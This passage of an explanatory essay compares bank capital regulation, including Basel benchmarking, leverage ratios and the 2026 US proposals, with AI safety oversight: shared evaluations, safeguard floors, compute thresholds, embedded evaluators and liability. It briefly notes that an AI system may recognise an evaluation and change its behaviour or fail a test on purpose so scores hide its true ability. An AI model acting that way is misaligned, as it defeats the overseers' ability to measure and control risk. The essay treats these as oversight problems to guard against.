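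The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, without weighting them by risk. Under the international rule, a bank's highest-quality capital (Tier 1) must equal at least 3% of those exposures. UBS would have needed $1.5 billion for its $50 billion of super-senior slices, which it measured as almost riskless. That is far less than the eventual loss of about $21.7 billion. But UBS held so much because the slices earned so little per dollar, so the requirement might still have discouraged the trade. If shareholders expected a 10% return, the capital would have cost $150 million a year, or 0.3% of the holding.

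### Banks value the same portfolio again

After the crisis, the Basel Committee repeated its 1994 experiment of giving several banks the same imaginary portfolio. Its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) covers fifteen banks and attributes about a quarter of the variation in their results to the different multipliers that supervisors applied.

A second round followed in the same year, with seventeen banks and more complex positions. For the most varied portfolio, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports capital requirements from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. Setting every multiplier to three did not narrow that range. Much depended on how far each model let different risks offset one another. Offsetting reduced the total by 60% at one bank and 87% at another, so if the separate risks added up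 to €100, the first bank would report €40 and the second €13. When the Committee recalculated VaR using the same length of price history, scaling and percentile method for every bank, the variation fell by about a third. The rest came from differences in the profits and losses that banks calculated for identical positions.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) now runs such an exercise every year. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) measures dispersion as (Q3 − Q1) / (Q3 + Q1), where a quarter of banks fall below Q1 and a quarter exceed Q3. The last column of the table converts this into the approximate ratio of Q3 to Q1.

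| Measure | Dispersion in 2021 | Dispersion in 2025 | Q3 divided by Q1 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 27% | 14% | 1.3 |
| Stressed VaR | 31% | 27% | 1.7 |
| Incremental risk charge | 43% | 43% | 2.5 |

Banks' VaR figures have become much more alike, but their figures for rarer losses have hardly converged. Stressed VaR figures differ partly because banks may choose different crisis periods, and they differ less when the EBA compares only banks that use 2008–2009.

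A narrow spread doesn't prove that the figures are right, since every bank may have missed the same risk. The exercises are more useful for finding outliers. The EBA sends national supervisors a list of the outliers, and the supervisors ask those banks for an explanation.

### The dog and the frisbee

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, thought regulators should have simplified the rules instead of repairing them. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) point out that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. The first Basel Accord was 30 pages long, and the third was 616. A large bank's models could contain several million estimated parameters, many based on only a few years of data.

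Their statistical argument is that a complex model fitted to a small sample picks up accidents in the data. They simulated share prices with a known pattern of volatility and tested how well different models predicted it. The correct model beat a much simpler one only when it had more than 100,000 days of data, or about 400 years of trading.

They also examined about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. By their definition, 37 of these failed in the crisis. Before the crisis, the failed banks had about the same risk-weighted capital ratios as the survivors. Their leverage ratios were lower by an average of 1.2 percentage points, so the leverage ratio, though cruder, was a better guide to which banks were weak.

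The result reversed for 8,500 mostly small American banks, where risk-weighted capital predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. One explanation is that small banks are simpler, so risk weights describe them better. The other is that American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, which may have led them to choose riskier assets.

That second explanation is the standard objection to simple rules. A 3% leverage ratio and a Tier 1 minimum of 6% of risk-weighted assets require the same capital when the average risk weight is 50%. A bank whose average risk weight is 30% needs $3 of Tier 1 capital per $100 of assets under the leverage ratio and only $1.80 under the risk-based rule. It can therefore replace safe assets with riskier ones until the average reaches 50% without needing more capital.

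Morgan, Choi and Holcomb found that American banks covered by a new leverage rule moved into riskier, higher-yielding securities compared with other banks. They started almost as soon as regulators finalised the rule in 2014, nearly four years before it took effect. Yet the banks' overall risk did not rise, apparently because those under most pressure from the rule also raised their capital the most. The Liberty Street Economics (2020) summary of their research still warns that banks will exploit simple leverage rules.

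The critics were right about how banks would behave, but this evidence does not support the fear that a leverage ratio makes banks more dangerous. It does weaken Haldane and Madouros's comparison of large banks, because many of those banks had no binding leverage ratio in 2006 and so no reason to manipulate it. Haldane and Madouros recognise the danger and suggest giving the two ratios equal weight, so that a bank that games one would still have to meet the other.

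### The rules in 2026

American regulators first proposed adopting the new international standards in 2023, with much higher capital requirements, and met a strong backlash. On 19 March 2026 they replaced that plan with a milder proposal. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would base capital for trading on expected shortfall instead of VaR, with a standardised formula as a fallback. It would also stop the largest banks from using internal models to set capital for loans.

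Banks would keep some discretion. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) notes that a company would qualify for a 65% risk weight if the bank's own rating system classed it as investment grade. A $100 loan to such a company would require $5.20 of capital instead of the usual $8. German banks gave lower default estimates when the estimates affected their capital requirements, so supervisors have reason to watch which companies banks rate just above the investment-grade cutoff.

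The proposal also weakens two of the repairs to market risk models. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* describes it as rejecting the output floor for market risk. In some circumstances, the standardised figure would instead become a ceiling. If the standardised figure were $100 million and the model's were $120 million, the bank would need only $100 million in capital. A ceiling reduces the cost of an honest high estimate, but it does not protect against a low one. Simpson Thacher explain that desks failing the attribution test would face no automatic penalty for the first three years.

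Regulators already weakened the leverage backstop in late 2025. According to the agencies' figures in Debevoise, the leverage rule required 99% as much capital as the risk-based rules at the nine largest bank holding companies before the change, and about 77% after it. The Federal Reserve (2026) expects the new proposals to lower total capital modestly but leave it far above its level before the financial crisis. The proposals had no effective date, and on 1 December EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise them.

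The European Union began to phase in the output floor in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030. It has twice postponed the new market risk requirements, most recently to January 2027, largely because the United States had not adopted them. Britain plans to start most of its version of the Basel standards in January 2027 and the part on internal market risk models a year later. The standards do not let a bank hold less capital because a rival does, but governments have delayed them because banks elsewhere would face looser rules.

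Only a minority of banks now use internal models. The EBA exercise covered every EU banking group with an approved market risk model, a total of 43 groups in 13 countries.

### One AI model, several assessors

The bank exercises gave several banks the same portfolio and compared how they measured its risk. The AI equivalent would be to give the safety teams of several developers the same model, perhaps one that anyone can download, and ask each team which of the model's dangerous abilities cross a threshold. This would compare the teams' assessments, unlike the common tests AI researchers usually have in mind, which use one set of questions for every model so that outsiders can compare the models.

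Such an exercise would expose differences in how teams elicit a model's capabilities. If the model completes a dangerous task in 5% of independent attempts, a team that allows one attempt would report a success rate of 5%, while a team that allows thirty would report 79%. If the organisers then fixed the number of attempts, any remaining gap would come from tools, prompts or judgement. No team would have a product at stake, so the results would show honest differences in method. A team that used weaker methods on its own models than in the exercise would have to explain why.

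The banking record suggests that repeated exercises can bring methods closer together, at least for ordinary risks. But an AI system, unlike a bank's portfolio, may recognise an exercise and change its behaviour. The Basel Committee also thought some variety among banks' risk models was desirable, since identical ones could make the whole banking system unstable. AI assessors would therefore do better to agree on a minimum level of effort than on a single method.

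One outside assessor, METR, has already examined several developers in the same period. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. Using the same assessor makes the four companies' results more comparable, but it can't show whether another assessor would have reached the same conclusions.

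### A floor and a margin for AI

Safeguards can't be set at 72.5% of a standard amount, as capital requirements can, so a floor for AI would have to be a list of minimum safeguards. Every model above a certain size, or above a certain score on an outside body's test, might need protection against theft and filters that block help with weapons, even if its developer had judged it harmless. As with the output floor, the developer would then gain less from a lenient assessment.

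The trigger has to be something the developer can't adjust. In its second exercise, the Basel Committee examined a floor under the models for complex credit trades. Banks calculated that floor from their own estimates of default, and it varied more from bank to bank than any of the model results it was meant to backstop. A floor based on risk tiers that each AI developer defines for itself would have the same flaw. California's law enforces each developer's own framework, which makes the developer's promises harder to break but doesn't set a common minimum.

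The drawback of a floor is that some harmless models get safeguards they don't need. Banks have the same complaint about standardised formulas, but in AI the harm from too little protection exceeds the harm from too much by a wider margin. An unnecessary filter annoys customers and costs money, but a model that lacks a necessary filter could help someone build a weapon.

The AI counterpart of the banks' multiplier is to act before a model reaches the threshold. Suppose a threshold is 50 points on a test whose random error has a standard deviation of 5 points. To have only a 1% chance of missing a model that is exactly at the threshold, a developer should act at

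50 − 2.33 × 5 ≈ 38 points.

If models also gain about 4 points between one round of tests and the next, the developer should act at 34. Outsiders can check the basis for both parts of this margin, which they could not do for the multiplier of three. Testers can measure the random error by repeating the test and the gain by comparing successive models.

The calculation assumes that errors are random. If a model fails on purpose, or the testers leave out a tool that attackers would use, the score could be 10 when the true ability is 60, and a 16-point margin would not help. Multiplying VaR by three failed in the same way for positions with a measured risk near zero. A margin can make up for random error in a test, but regulators also need a backstop that doesn't depend on the test, in case it misses the danger completely.

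### Compute as a backstop

Compute thresholds can play the role for AI that the leverage ratio plays for banks. A developer may be wrong about what its model can do, but it knows roughly how many operations the training took. The large banks in Haldane and Madouros's sample support the general idea, since the leverage ratio, though crude, worked for them where a more refined measure had failed.

A compute threshold, however, becomes outdated faster than a leverage ratio, because each operation of computing power becomes more useful as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be reproduced with about 10²⁴ in two years, far below the European threshold. Regulators would have to lower the threshold regularly to keep covering models with the same abilities, which would bring in many more developers. Inflation has the opposite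 effect on dollar thresholds, gradually making them stricter, so the American bank proposal would raise its thresholds with inflation every two years.

Developers would also adapt, as banks did. A company could stop training just below the limit, or shift computing power from training to answering users' questions. The study of the leverage rule suggests that developers would start adapting when the law passed, perhaps years before it applied, and that a rule can be useful even if firms work around part of it. The best protection is probably to make both a crude rule and a detailed assessment binding, as Haldane and Madouros proposed for banks, so that a developer can't escape safeguards by satisfying only one of them.

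### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees now had access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what the METR employees publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

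OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A month's delay could mean that the public reads a report only after the model is released, since GPT-6 Astra went on sale 27 days after OpenAI's first warning about its hacking ability.

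Banking gives some support for close supervision, since weak banks seem to have had less freedom to pick lenient models in countries with more supervisors per bank. But JPMorgan's regulator received e-mails about the breached limit and the new model and apparently never asked about them. Access to information is of little use to an examiner who regards the company as low-risk or has too much to read.

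METR has at least asked Anthropic questions. For its review of the company's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR received answers to more than two dozen questions and saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the report's public version. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026), which covers Anthropic's February risk report, drew partly on evidence from that earlier review. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the February report along the lines the updated review anticipated.

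AI evaluators lack a bank examiner's powers. A bank supervisor can demand documents, refuse to approve a model and order a bank to hold more capital, and the bank can't replace its supervisor with a friendlier one. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. A developer that expected a damaging report could narrow the next agreement or choose another evaluator, which puts pressure on evaluators that want to keep their access. A law that gave evaluators a right of entry and let a public body appoint them would remove most of that pressure. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would be a step in that direction.

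The AI arrangements are better than bank supervision in one respect, because METR can tell the public what it found while the model is still in use. Bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential, and it took a Senate investigation for the public to learn what JPMorgan's regulator had known. However, METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods would affect two of the leading developers at once.

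### Who pays for a disaster?

Bank capital makes owners bear losses before the public does. Liability, insurance or a compulsory reserve could do the same for AI, and each would give a developer a financial reason to reduce risks that its thresholds miss.

This should work reasonably well for accidents that a company can afford. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and an insurer would charge somewhat more than that. If better safeguards halved the chance, the developer could save about $5 million a year in premiums. An insurer that pays claims also has a reason to inspect the safeguards, and unlike the developer, it gains nothing from an early release.

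For the largest disasters the incentive mostly disappears. Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only

$50 billion / 10,000 = $5 million.

Other people bear the remaining 95%. Precommitment had the same weakness, since a regulator can't fine a bank that has already collapsed.

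Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller accident that reveals a risk of catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. If a developer's conduct created $100 million of expected catastrophic harm, and such conduct led to a revealing accident one time in ten, damages of $1 billion per accident would make the developer pay $100 million on average. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never occurred, with no better evidence than the developer or the regulator has.

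A capital requirement based on the developer's own risk estimate would recreate the central problem of VaR, because every reduction in the estimate would free up money. The bank capital rules for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, failed systems and lawsuits, are a better precedent. These losses resemble AI accidents more than trading losses do, because the worst are rare and often have new causes. Large American banks have used their own models to calculate how much capital they need for operational risk. The 2026 proposal would replace those models with a formula based mainly on the volume of a bank's business, in line with the international standard.

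An AI reserve could likewise depend on revenue or on the computing power a developer uses. The developer couldn't lower it by choosing an easier test, but it would also get no credit for being careful. American nuclear law deals with part of this problem by making plant owners share the cost of a large accident. Each owner must buy insurance, and if an accident at any plant in the country costs more than that plant's insurance covers, every owner must contribute to a common pool, up to a legal limit. If AI developers had to do the same, each would have a financial reason to care about its competitors' safeguards, especially the weakest ones.
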